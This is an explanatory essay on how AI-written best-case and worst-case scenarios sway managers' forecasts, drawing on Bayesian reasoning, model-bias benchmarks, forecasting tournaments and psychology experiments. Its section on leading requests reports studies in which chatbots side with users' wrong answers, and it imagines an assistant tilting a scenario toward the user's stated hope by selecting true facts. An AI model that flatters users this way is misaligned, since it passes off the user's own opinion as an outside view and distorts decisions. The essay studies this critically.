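# How AI-written scenario narratives shift their readers' forecasts and plans

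## What scenario narratives are and how a reader should weigh them

A scenario narrative, or scenario, is a short story about one way the future might unfold. Planners in companies and governments have written them for decades, usually several at a time, to help people making decisions consider more than one future. AI assistants, which are chat programs built on large language models, will now write them for anyone who asks. People often ask for both an optimistic scenario, or best case, in which things go better than expected, and a pessimistic scenario, or worst case, in which they go worse.

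Suppose a manager must forecast next week's demand for a mobile phone, Product K. The manager has the demand figures for the past 20 weeks, which average 121.6 units and range from 99, in the latest week, to 139. An assistant then adds two stories. In the hopeful one, the phone has a fair price, good features and warm reviews, and the economy may lift demand slightly. In the gloomy one, the company has fallen out with the supplier of a key part, production may stop until it finds a new supplier, and demand will probably dip if customers hear of it.

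Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave these figures and stories to business students in an experiment reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. The materials were on paper and no AI was involved, but an assistant could write a similar pair of stories in a minute or two.

The manager now needs to produce a point forecast, which is a single best estimate of a future quantity (here perhaps 122), and a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Product K's weekly figures have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the mean) of about 13 units. If they follow the bell-shaped normal curve, an 80% interval runs from about 105 to 138. Of the past 20 weeks, 16 (80%) fall inside that range.

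"Scenarios are not forecasts," Goodwin and colleagues write. If demand in week 21 turned out to be 110, that would count against the forecast of 122 but fall well inside the interval. It would refute neither story, because neither includes a probability or even a number. Some of the students got a second version of the stories that described the same events in stronger language, with "somewhat lower" demand changed to "significantly lower" and the supplier problems called "vital". A reader can't learn from the stronger wording how likely the supplier is to stop delivering.

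### From Shell's planners to the assistant

Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner reports in *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, that the name "scenarios" came from Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's acquaintances in the film industry. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, two planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, took up the method and began working together at headquarters in 1971. During 1972 and early 1973 they warned Shell's managers that oil, then about $2 a barrel, could reach $10. The price was $13 by 1975.

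Shell's early attempts went badly, for a reason that bears directly on Product K. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes an exercise in France that combined two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market. The four resulting scenarios were tidy but didn't help with any decision. A later set for top management was plausible and internally consistent, but it didn't help either. Wack called these "first-generation" scenarios. He gives the example of a planner who writes that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel in ten years, which adds nothing because everyone already knew the price might go up or down.

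Shell's later scenarios started from causes. Wack compares them to news of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain knows that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. Shell's planners worked out what each oil-producing country stood to gain. They expected Iran's reserves to stop growing after about five years, and concluded that Iran would then rather raise prices than pump more. The scenarios were valuable because of the research behind them. A hopeful and a gloomy paragraph about a phone, written on request, look much more like Shell's first generation of scenarios.

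The method spread, and people applied it more loosely. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) repeats another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos". Kleiner reports a complaint by Napier Collyns, a Shell veteran, that years of research had shrunk to a workshop of three or four days.

AI further shortens the time it takes to produce scenarios. George Shinkle of UNSW Business School says in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* that a two-day offsite can now start with a 20-minute AI conversation that yields a dozen futures. Shinkle and two co-authors also propose a way to rank these scenarios, in which managers score the probability of each from one to five. That score is the managers' judgment and not part of the scenario itself.

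It is harder to say how many organisations use AI to develop scenarios. The best count comes from the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper written with the OECD, which surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. About two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users, or roughly 70 people, applied it to scenario development. Respondents came from professional networks of foresight specialists, so the survey doesn't cover ordinary managers who use a chatbot. Most of the specialists limited AI to simpler research tasks such as scanning and summarising, while a smaller group had it suggest scenarios from uploaded data.

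In the journal *Futures* in July 2026, René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared two cycles of a yearly planning process at Siemens Professional Education, one that people ran alone in 2023 and one with AI assistance in 2025. The time needed to draft a profile of one trend fell from about 3.5 hours to 1.25. The team worked through 16 outside reports instead of 3, and its long-list of trends grew from 73 to 87. The whole cycle took as long as before because it follows the company's planning calendar. The team was drafting trend profiles, not scenarios, and people chose every source before the AI was used. Even so, participants found that the extra breadth made it harder to set priorities, because with more options everything began to look relevant.

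### What a requested story is evidence of

Readers can use Bayes' rule, the theorem for how evidence should change a belief, to decide how much weight to give a scenario narrative. The odds that a belief is true after reading a text equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability that the text would appear if the belief were true and divided by the probability that it would appear if the belief were false. A text should therefore raise a belief only if the text would be more likely to appear if the belief were true than if it were false.

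Suppose the manager thinks there is one chance in ten that demand for Product K is about to drop, which is odds of 1 to 9, and asks for a pessimistic scenario. The assistant would write one on request whether demand was about to drop or hold steady, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. The same is true of the optimistic scenario, and therefore of the two together. A warning that nobody requested can change the odds. If a program reads the company's supplier correspondence and raises an alarm only when it finds trouble, the alarm is more likely when there is trouble, and the manager should take notice.

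*The Bottom Line*, an essay by the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes two boxes for sale, one of which holds a diamond. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a clever arguer. A curious inquirer studies the boxes before writing a conclusion, so that conclusion depends on the boxes. The clever arguer's conclusion depends only on which owner paid more, even if both write the same words.

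A harder case arises when everything in the text is true. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a companion essay by Yudkowsky, describes an arguer who may state only facts but may choose which ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of customer reviews are complaints when a product is healthy and 30% when it is in trouble. If a manager reads three reviews drawn at random and all three are complaints, that result is 27 times as likely for a troubled product (0.3³ against 0.1³), and it should raise the manager's estimate of the chance of trouble from 10% to 75%. Now suppose an assistant searches 200 reviews for material for a gloomy story and quotes the same three complaints, word for word. The quotations are genuine, but the assistant would have found three complaints whether or not the product was in trouble, so the manager's estimate should stay at 10%.

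The reader therefore has to judge how the facts got into the text, and may judge wrongly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a formal model of this. In simplified form, the user's new belief in a hypothesis H is proportional to

p′(reply | facts) × p(facts | H) × old belief in H

where p′ is the user's own picture of how the bot turns facts into replies. If the user takes the bot to be impartial, the first factor makes no difference and every reply counts in full. The bot in the model may in fact be sycophantic, which is to say that it picks a true fact, or invents a false one, to support whatever the user has just said. A user with the wrong p′ can then reason flawlessly and still grow steadily surer of something false.

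Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove a related result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Imagine many readers who each think explanation A is 70% likely and explanation B 30% likely. Each names one explanation, with 70% naming A and 30% naming B, and an AI supplies an example that fits it. The readers mistake the example for a new observation of the world and update their beliefs. Their average belief is still exactly 70 to 30, so the group has learned nothing. If the exchange continues, each reader keeps seeing examples that fit the first guess. About 70% of readers become nearly certain of A and 30% nearly certain of B, regardless of which is true.

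They also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 with a chatbot's help, stating a guess and their confidence in each of three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "rising by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Of the people who were shown random even triples regardless of their guess, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% of those with an unmodified chatbot did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was instructed to agree with them. Finding a number rule is very different from judging a story about a supplier, but one result is relevant to pairs of scenarios. When the chatbot was instructed to contradict the guess, 14.1% found the rule, about half the rate for random examples. An example chosen to contradict a guess is still a selected example,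 and asking for a gloomy story as well as a hopeful one does not make either a sample of what happens to phones.

The strength of a case should still count for something, because a strong case takes work to make, and for many false claims nobody can make one. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* proposes, as a rule of thumb, that readers of an article arguing for X move towards X if its evidence is stronger than they expected and away from X if it is weaker.

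Suppose the assistant can search the company's files. If a fall in demand is coming, there is a 60% chance that it will find a documented supplier dispute; if not, the chance is 10%. A gloomy story that cites such a document should raise the manager's estimate of a fall in demand from 10% to 40%. A gloomy story that cites no document, only competition and changing tastes, should lower the estimate to just under 5%. Polish no longer counts for much, because a language model writes fluent, plausible paragraphs for true and false futures alike. Only the parts that the manager can check, such as the document and its date, can count as evidence.

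### What a pair of scenarios may rightly change

A story that contains no evidence can still remind a manager of something they had overlooked, such as that a key part comes from a single firm. An ideal Bayesian would not need the reminder, but for a manager it is a legitimate reason to think again, and it is the strongest argument for using scenarios. Shinkle describes a manufacturer whose executives had dismissed bland supply-chain stories, then invested in local sourcing after AI recast them as a vivid worst case, a year-long geopolitical blockade. The story may have helped the executives by drawing their attention to a dependence on distant suppliers that they had overlooked. But the anecdote is also consistent with their having known of it all along and being moved only by the vividness, in which case it is hard to say what they learned.

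Once a scenario has pointed to a neglected possibility, the arithmetic is simple. Goodwin and colleagues made their demand series by adding random noise to a constant level of 125 units, so take 125 as the forecast before any stories. Suppose the manager decides that the hopeful events would bring demand to 150 and the gloomy ones to 90, and gives each a probability of 0.1, leaving 0.8 for business as usual. The new mean is

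0.1 × 150 + 0.8 × 125 + 0.1 × 90 = 15 + 100 + 9 = 124.

Taking the two dramatic stories seriously has moved the central forecast by one unit, but it has widened the 80% interval by about 40%. With week-to-week noise of 12.5 units around each of the three levels, the interval goes from about 109–141 to about 101–146.

A reader can also run the calculation backwards, from a revised forecast to the probabilities it implies. A manager who reads the same two stories and cuts the forecast from 125 to 110 has, in effect, given the gloomy story a probability of 43% and the hopeful one 0%, which few would defend once it is put that way.

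The probabilities have to come from evidence outside the stories, such as past supplier disputes and the 20 weeks of data, in which demand never fell as low as 90. Product K presumably had its fair price and warm reviews during those weeks, so the average of 121.6 already reflects them, and adjusting the forecast for them would count them twice. Only something new should shift the forecast, and the interval should widen only if the old one left out the danger.

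The figures of 150 and 90 are forecasts, each conditional on its story coming true. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues state a norm for such forecasts in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*: each scenario belongs to its own possible world, so what a reader infers from one should not depend on whether the other is also shown. For example, a reader who would forecast 90 units from the supplier stoppage scenario alone should still forecast 90 when an optimistic scenario comes before it.

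### Measuring the weight readers give

To compare what readers do with what they should do, researchers need a measure. The usual one is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first).

A manager who first says 122, hears 142 from an adviser and settles on 127 has moved 5 of the 20 units between the first estimate and the advice, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and 1 means the manager adopted it. The weight is negative if the manager moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice equals the first estimate.

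The right weight depends on the kind of advice. When an adviser is as accurate as the manager and makes independent errors, the best final estimate is the average of the two, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. For a scenario, the right weight is its probability. If the manager gives the gloomy story alone a 10% chance, the forecast should move from 125 to 121.5. That is 3.5 of the 35 units between the forecast and the story's figure, a weight of 0.1. Results from experiments that measure how far people follow an AI's numerical forecast therefore do not apply directly to stories.

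This scale is awkward for pairs of scenarios. If a manager reads both and lowers the forecast from 125 to 115, the weight is 0.29 for the pessimistic scenario and −0.4 for the optimistic one. Goodwin and colleagues instead compared forecasters who had seen a pair with others who had seen only the data. The pattern suggested that readers lean towards the congruent scenario, the one that points the same way as the latest movement in the data. For Product K, whose last figure was 99, that is the pessimistic one.

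Forecasters must also judge their uncertainty. They are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that their 80% intervals contain the outcome about eight times in ten. They are overconfident if they state more certainty, or give narrower intervals, than the outcomes justify. Goodwin and colleagues asked their students how likely demand was to land within 5% of their point forecast. For a forecast of 125, that range is about 119 to 131. The correct probability is 38% in the less variable series, where the standard deviation is 12.5, and 20% in the more variable ones. A student who forecasts 140 and is 80% confident that demand will land within 5% of it is treating demand as if its standard deviation were about 5.5 units, less than half the true figure for even the least variable product.

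## The optimism and other biases in what AI models predict

An assistant that writes a hopeful and a gloomy story about Product K chooses whether demand falls to 110 or to 90 and whether to mention the warm reviews. If the manager asks how likely each story is, it also has to give a probability. A model that consistently leans one way in these choices passes that bias on to everyone who uses it, including the manager.

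Researchers have mostly measured this bias in numbers. They ask a model for a probability, a point forecast or an interval, and compare the answer with the outcome or with another answer from the same model. Their results apply directly when an assistant includes figures in a story, but they have hardly studied whether a model that forecasts too high also writes more optimistic prose.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100

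Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short situations, such as a neighbourhood clothing store deciding whether to sell online. They asked 16 models two separate questions about each one: how likely the good outcome was, and how likely it was not to happen. The two answers should add up to 100. Their score, averaged over the situations, is

Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad)).

They read a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models scored above zero, from Gemini Pro 3.1 at +4.2 to Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash at +16.6, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero.

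The label doesn't fit the formula, because Skew simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives the store an 80% chance of profit and a 40% chance of no profit scores +20, and so does a model that answers 40% and 80%. A consistently optimistic model that answers 80% and 20% scores zero. The score measures whether a model overrates whichever outcome the question names. The averages that Cho and Koshiyama give for six of the models show this.

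| Model | Good outcome (%) | Bad outcome (%) | Skew | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | pessimistic |

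Three of the five "optimistic" models gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. This doesn't show that they are pessimistic, because the situations are invented and nobody knows the true probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama themselves attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to the model inflating its probabilities for both good and bad outcomes.

The narrower finding is more useful for scenarios, because a request for a best or worst case names a good or bad outcome. If GPT-5.4 treated Product K as it treated the clothing store, a manager who asked in separate chats for the chance that demand would rise and the chance that it wouldn't would get two figures that sum to about 110%, so each scenario would look slightly more likely than it should.

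Cho and Koshiyama also tested how alignment training affects the score by comparing 11 "base" models, trained only to continue text, with the chat versions made from them by further training. In all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, the chat version scored lower, by 5.6 to 16.2 points. In all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, it scored higher, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. This is decent evidence that the later training changes the score and that the direction depends on the developer's training method. It is weaker evidence for their broader claim that making a model more helpful also skews its probabilities, because training took Qwen3-14B from +16.1 to almost zero. They suggest that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's gave more weight to truthfulness, but they haven't tested that explanation.

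Two of their side experiments show how what a user types can change the estimates. When a situation included the true chance, such as a 25% acceptance rate, every model repeated it and the bias vanished. But adding one sentence of good or bad news moved the estimates a long way. The good-news and bad-news versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A sentence saying that a founder has ten years of industry experience is real information, so it should move the estimate somewhat, but nobody can say how much. A scenario contains many such sentences, so a manager who asks for a forecast in the same chat, just after the assistant has written a gloomy story, may get a lower figure because of it.

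### Extending the latest trend

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, compared GPT-4o's forecasts with real outcomes. They gave it 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks, asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the following week, and repeated this for 1,283 such groups. Over a week or so, individual stocks that have recently risen tend to slip, and those that have recently fallen tend to recover. GPT-4o put the most weight on the latest weeks and ranked recent winners high, as people often do, so the stocks it ranked higher tended to do slightly worse. Relabelling the same numbers as changes in cash flow made little difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extended trends in much the same way on monthly returns for the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

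They then drew 500 cases from 1926 to 2023. In each, they gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return, with an 80% interval. Its average forecast was 2.0%, while returns averaged 1.38% in the data it was given and 1.12% in the months it forecast. The forecasts were too high partly because the model rarely predicted a loss. Its intervals contained the actual return 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple interval taken from the historical data. Although its average forecast was too high, more returns landed above its intervals (19%) than below them (11%).

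Stock returns are noisy, and a critic could object that nobody knows the right forecast. Simulated data remove that objection. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, repeated with AI models an experiment that other economists had designed for people. Each series followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where μ is a constant, ε is random noise and ρ is the share of one period's value that carries over into the next. The model saw 40 values, forecast the next two, saw one more value and forecast again. From its forecasts the researchers could work out the ρ that it was in effect using. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash used one that was too high. Their larger counterparts came close to the true value.

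Product K shows the effect of the mistake. Nothing carries over from one week's demand to the next, so ρ is zero and the right forecast after a week of 99 is still 125. A model that acted as if ρ were 0.3 would forecast 125 − 0.3 × 26, or about 117, so its gloomy story would start from a baseline that was already too low.

The larger models' good results are encouraging, and they fit a wider pattern in the same study. On ten questions about probability and belief, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all of them correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. But larger models don't reliably avoid the bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is large and newer than any of these, still extended trends in the stock index. Real series may be harder than simulated ones because the model has to judge for itself how much carries over.

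### Whether better prompts help

Careful prompting has so far reduced these biases only modestly. The best prompt that Chen and colleagues tried cut GPT-4o's trend-following by about 30%. It had the model reflect on a well-known paper about investors who extrapolate, then rewrite its own instructions. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think as a rational investor helped a little, but adding further useful information to that instruction did not. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they estimate removed about a third of the bias.

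Another idea is to ask for several estimates and average them. This can work with people because the errors in separate guesses partly cancel. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested it on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In one example, the models judged how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked directly, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Asked for five weighted estimates, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5% that averaged 1.925%. It wrote all five in a single response, each with the earlier ones in view, so there was little independent error to cancel.

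Jhang made 45 predictions in advance. Eleven held up, but only one of those effects, an increase in gpt-oss-120b's error, was larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. In a later experiment, prompts that asked for weights as well as estimates raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. Prompts that walked the model through the arithmetic of Bayes' rule did much better. An assistant that writes two stories and gives each a probability in the same reply does something close to what Jhang tested, so the manager has no reason to treat those probabilities as a correction.

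### Requests that lean

Sycophancy, or siding with the user, is the one source of slant that the user triggers. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models agreed with a user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average when the user said "I believe the answer is X." The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

Some of that agreement may come from models that didn't know the answer anyway. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) sets a stricter test by counting only exam questions that a model still answers correctly when the options change places. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one wrong opinion from the user overturned the right answer on 32.8% of these questions. Pushback without any argument overturned it on 38.6% for the same model, 10.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B-it,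 though the Gemma figure rests on only 12 questions that flipped. These are small open models, and their rates vary too much for any one of them to represent AI models in general.

The wording of a prompt also affects a model's answer. Wang and colleagues found that an opinion in the first person sways models more than the same opinion attributed to someone else, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites evidence that rebuttals with citations are the most effective at changing a model's answer, and that phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" affect its output.

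An assistant that writes a hopeful story when asked for one is following instructions. Sycophancy can do harm when the request doesn't specify whether the story should be hopeful. Suppose the manager types, "I'm sure demand for Product K is about to recover. Write a realistic scenario for next quarter." The assistant might build the story around the positive reviews and give the supplier dispute half a sentence, without writing anything false. The manager would then take the scenario as an outside view, even though it partly repeated the manager's own opinion.

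To measure how much a leading request tilts a story, a researcher could give a model the same data many times, vary only the opinion in the request, and have readers who can't see the request rate how hopeful each story is. The experiments above scored answers to questions with one right answer, which is much easier. Cho and Koshiyama believed they had ruled out sycophancy as a cause of their results, because estimates barely changed when the situation concerned "you" or "a close friend" instead of a stranger. But those prompts contained no opinion for the model to agree with. For now, it is reasonable to infer from the question-answering experiments that a leading request tilts a story, but the size of the effect is unknown.

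### How accurate the forecasts are

A forecaster with all these faults can still beat the alternatives, and AI systems have improved fast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared models with the forecasting site Metaculus on 464 questions. The best models did slightly better than the site's general crowd but much worse than its experts. Metaculus also runs tournaments in which a team of AI bots and a team of its own professional forecasters answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. On a scale where zero means a tie with the professionals, the bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the latest round it scored −0.26, a difference well within chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

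ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accuracy), gives a similar result. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely matched them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems were not compared with people forecasting in the same period. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same caveat. The Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem because people and AI systems forecast at the same time, and they also end in a near tie.

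Most of these bots are purpose-built. They search the news, run several models and combine the results. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also entered 65 bots of its own that gave ready-made models one standard prompt. The best used GPT-5.1 with a news search and was the only one of the 65 to finish in the top 20 of 173 bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised systems by about six months.

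An older model working without news did much worse. In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. For the current month, its squared error was 7.3 times that of the Cleveland Fed's published estimate, a typical miss of about 0.28 percentage points compared with 0.1 for the Cleveland Fed. It got the direction of the monthly change wrong 7 times out of 13, while the Cleveland Fed got it wrong twice. Its forecasts for the year ahead hardly moved from month to month, whatever inflation did. Adding the top ten web search results made these forecasts vary more but did not reliably make them more accurate. The model listed respectable sources for each forecast, but the researchers found no significant link between the sources it named and the numbers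 it gave.

The same model had appeared far more accurate on past events. When the researchers told it to pretend it was May 2021 and forecast inflation a year ahead, it answered 8.6% in 17.5% of its responses. Inflation had not passed 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%. The model had almost certainly learned the answer in training. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, treats claims of AI superiority as suspect when they rely on questions whose answers were already known.

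GPT-4 Turbo's stale inflation figures and GPT-4o's trend-chasing may both come from relying on whatever information the model had. GPT-4o was given recent numbers and leaned on them too hard, while GPT-4 Turbo had none and fell back on what it had learned in training. A manager who pastes 20 weeks of demand into the chat should worry more about trend-chasing, and one who asks about the economy without supplying data should worry more about stale figures.

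AI systems that score well on ordinary questions may be less accurate on the figures inside a scenario, which are conditional on its story. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

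The standard Metaculus prompt nonetheless requires the model to write a pair of scenarios before giving a probability. The model describes what happens if nothing changes, then one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. The manager should use the two stories about Product K in roughly the same way. The standard Metaculus bots all use much the same prompt, so their ranking can't show whether writing the stories improved the forecasts.

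## Why a future described in a story comes to seem more likely

Suppose the manager has read the assistant's gloomy story about Product K. The manager asked for the story and already knew every fact in it, so the estimated chance of a fall in demand should stay at one in ten, unless the story points to something the manager had overlooked. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that the estimate will rise anyway. Most asked participants to imagine or explain an outcome themselves, and others gave participants stories that people had written. One large experiment, published in 2025, used texts that ChatGPT wrote.

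### Imagining and explaining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an early test with 97 undergraduates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, one of the showpiece games that end the season, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

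That last result matters for forecasters because predicting a season record resembles making a point forecast more than answering a yes-or-no question about a bowl game does. The manager might come to feel that a drop in demand is more likely and still forecast 122 units. But one null result from 93 students is weak evidence that this would happen.

Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, but their predictions were no different from those of students who had only imagined it.

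Koehler reviewed studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed another account. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and then judge how well it fits what they know. Any task that includes this step should raise confidence, which would account for Carroll's finding that explaining added nothing. Koehler argued that the assumption changes how people think about the problem, how they weigh evidence and what further information they look for.

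A manager who has just read about the supplier dispute may stop asking what demand will be and start asking how the dispute would reduce it. Last week's 99 units then look like the first sign of trouble. Given Product K's average and spread, chance alone would produce a week that low about once in 24 weeks. But checking how well the story explains the 99 units doesn't prompt the manager to ask how well chance explains them. The manager then searches for emails from the supplier and doesn't look for earlier one-week dips.

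If a future seems more likely because it is easy to imagine, a vague story written by an assistant should have little effect on a reader's forecast. If it seems more likely because readers temporarily assume the story is true, any story they follow to the end should have some effect, however plain the prose, because following a story requires that assumption.

Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, showed that people can overestimate how likely an outcome is without being told to imagine it. They gave 30 students 45 pairs of words and asked what percentage of people, on hearing the first word, would answer with the second. The students' estimates averaged 49.6%, while the true average, taken from existing norms, was 9.4%. Every student's average estimate was too high.

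| Link between the words | True share (%) | Average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.4 |
| Weak | 4.4 | 62.1 |
| Strong | 23.9 | 78.5 |

Students hardly overestimated their recall of unrelated pairs. Weakly linked pairs produced the full effect, and a stronger link did not increase it. Koriat and colleagues attribute this to the second word, which draws attention to whatever in the first word fits it. Similarly, a sentence about a stoppage would draw the manager's attention to whatever in the company's files fits a stoppage, and every company's files contain something that does. The error is unlikely to be the same size for sales, because the manager has 20 weeks of figures to check against and the students had none.

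Many experiments have found that people judge an outcome more likely after thinking about how it could happen. Koriat and colleagues cite one in which people who explained one result of a football game thought it more likely than people who explained the opposite result. In another they cite, by Hoch (1984), people gave reasons why an event might and might not happen, and the side they considered first had more influence. Other studies found the same effect for committing a crime, winning a prize and catching a disease.

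In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested how imagining an event repeatedly affects how plausible it seems. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random into prompts, such as a friend, Fenway Park and a phone. The students had 12.5 seconds to imagine each of 90 future encounters, 30 pleasant, 30 unpleasant and 30 neutral. The next day they imagined half of them three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 again and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

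Imagining a pleasant encounter four times in a day instead of once raised its average plausibility rating from 2.47 to 2.81, and for unpleasant encounters the rating rose from 2.27 to 2.77. The rating for neutral encounters rose from 2.66 to 2.79, which could be due to chance. The students at first found the emotional encounters less plausible than the neutral ones, but after four rounds there was no difference. They also rated the encounters they had imagined four times as more detailed, although they had been told not to add detail. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to have the largest increases in their ratings of ease, detail and emotional arousal. The correlation was strongest for arousal, at 0.59.

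The effect has held up in small studies. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 people rated often-repeated events at 2.93 and less-repeated ones at 2.60. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2022) reports two experiments, with 32 and 69 people, in which belief rose only for events that people were unsure about. The statistical evidence for that rise was modest. Belief did not change for events that people already expected or thought implausible.

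Managers ask for scenarios about things they are unsure of, so this limit offers them little protection. A manager who requests the gloomy story, then a shorter version and then one for the board reads about the same stoppage three times. It is reasonable to expect the stoppage to seem more plausible by the third. However, these studies dealt with private encounters that people made up themselves, and they measured plausibility on a five-point scale, not probability.

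### Why detail convinces

A story about Product K needs a route from the dispute to the fall in demand. Suppose it has five steps: the dispute drags on, the supplier stops deliveries, the company runs out of the part before it finds another source, customers hear about it, and they hold off buying. Suppose also that the manager gives each step an 80% chance if the ones before it have happened. Each looks like a fairly safe bet. The chance that all five happen is

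0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A sixth step at the same odds would lower the probability to 0.26, but it would probably make the story better, because each step gives a reason for the next.

Five steps at 80% each give this particular story a 33% chance of coming true. Demand could also fall for other reasons, so the total chance of a fall is higher than that. A manager who put the chance of a fall at 10% before reading can't consistently accept all five 80% figures as well. To fit that 10% estimate, the steps would have to average about 63% each, or less if demand could fall in other ways.

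The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda who had been an outspoken student concerned with social justice. In one version, 85% of respondents thought it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that Linda was a bank teller. Psychologists have reproduced this result many times. Jhang asked AI models the same kind of question about a birdwatching lorry driver.

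Another of their experiments is closer to scenario planning. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, mostly professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together.

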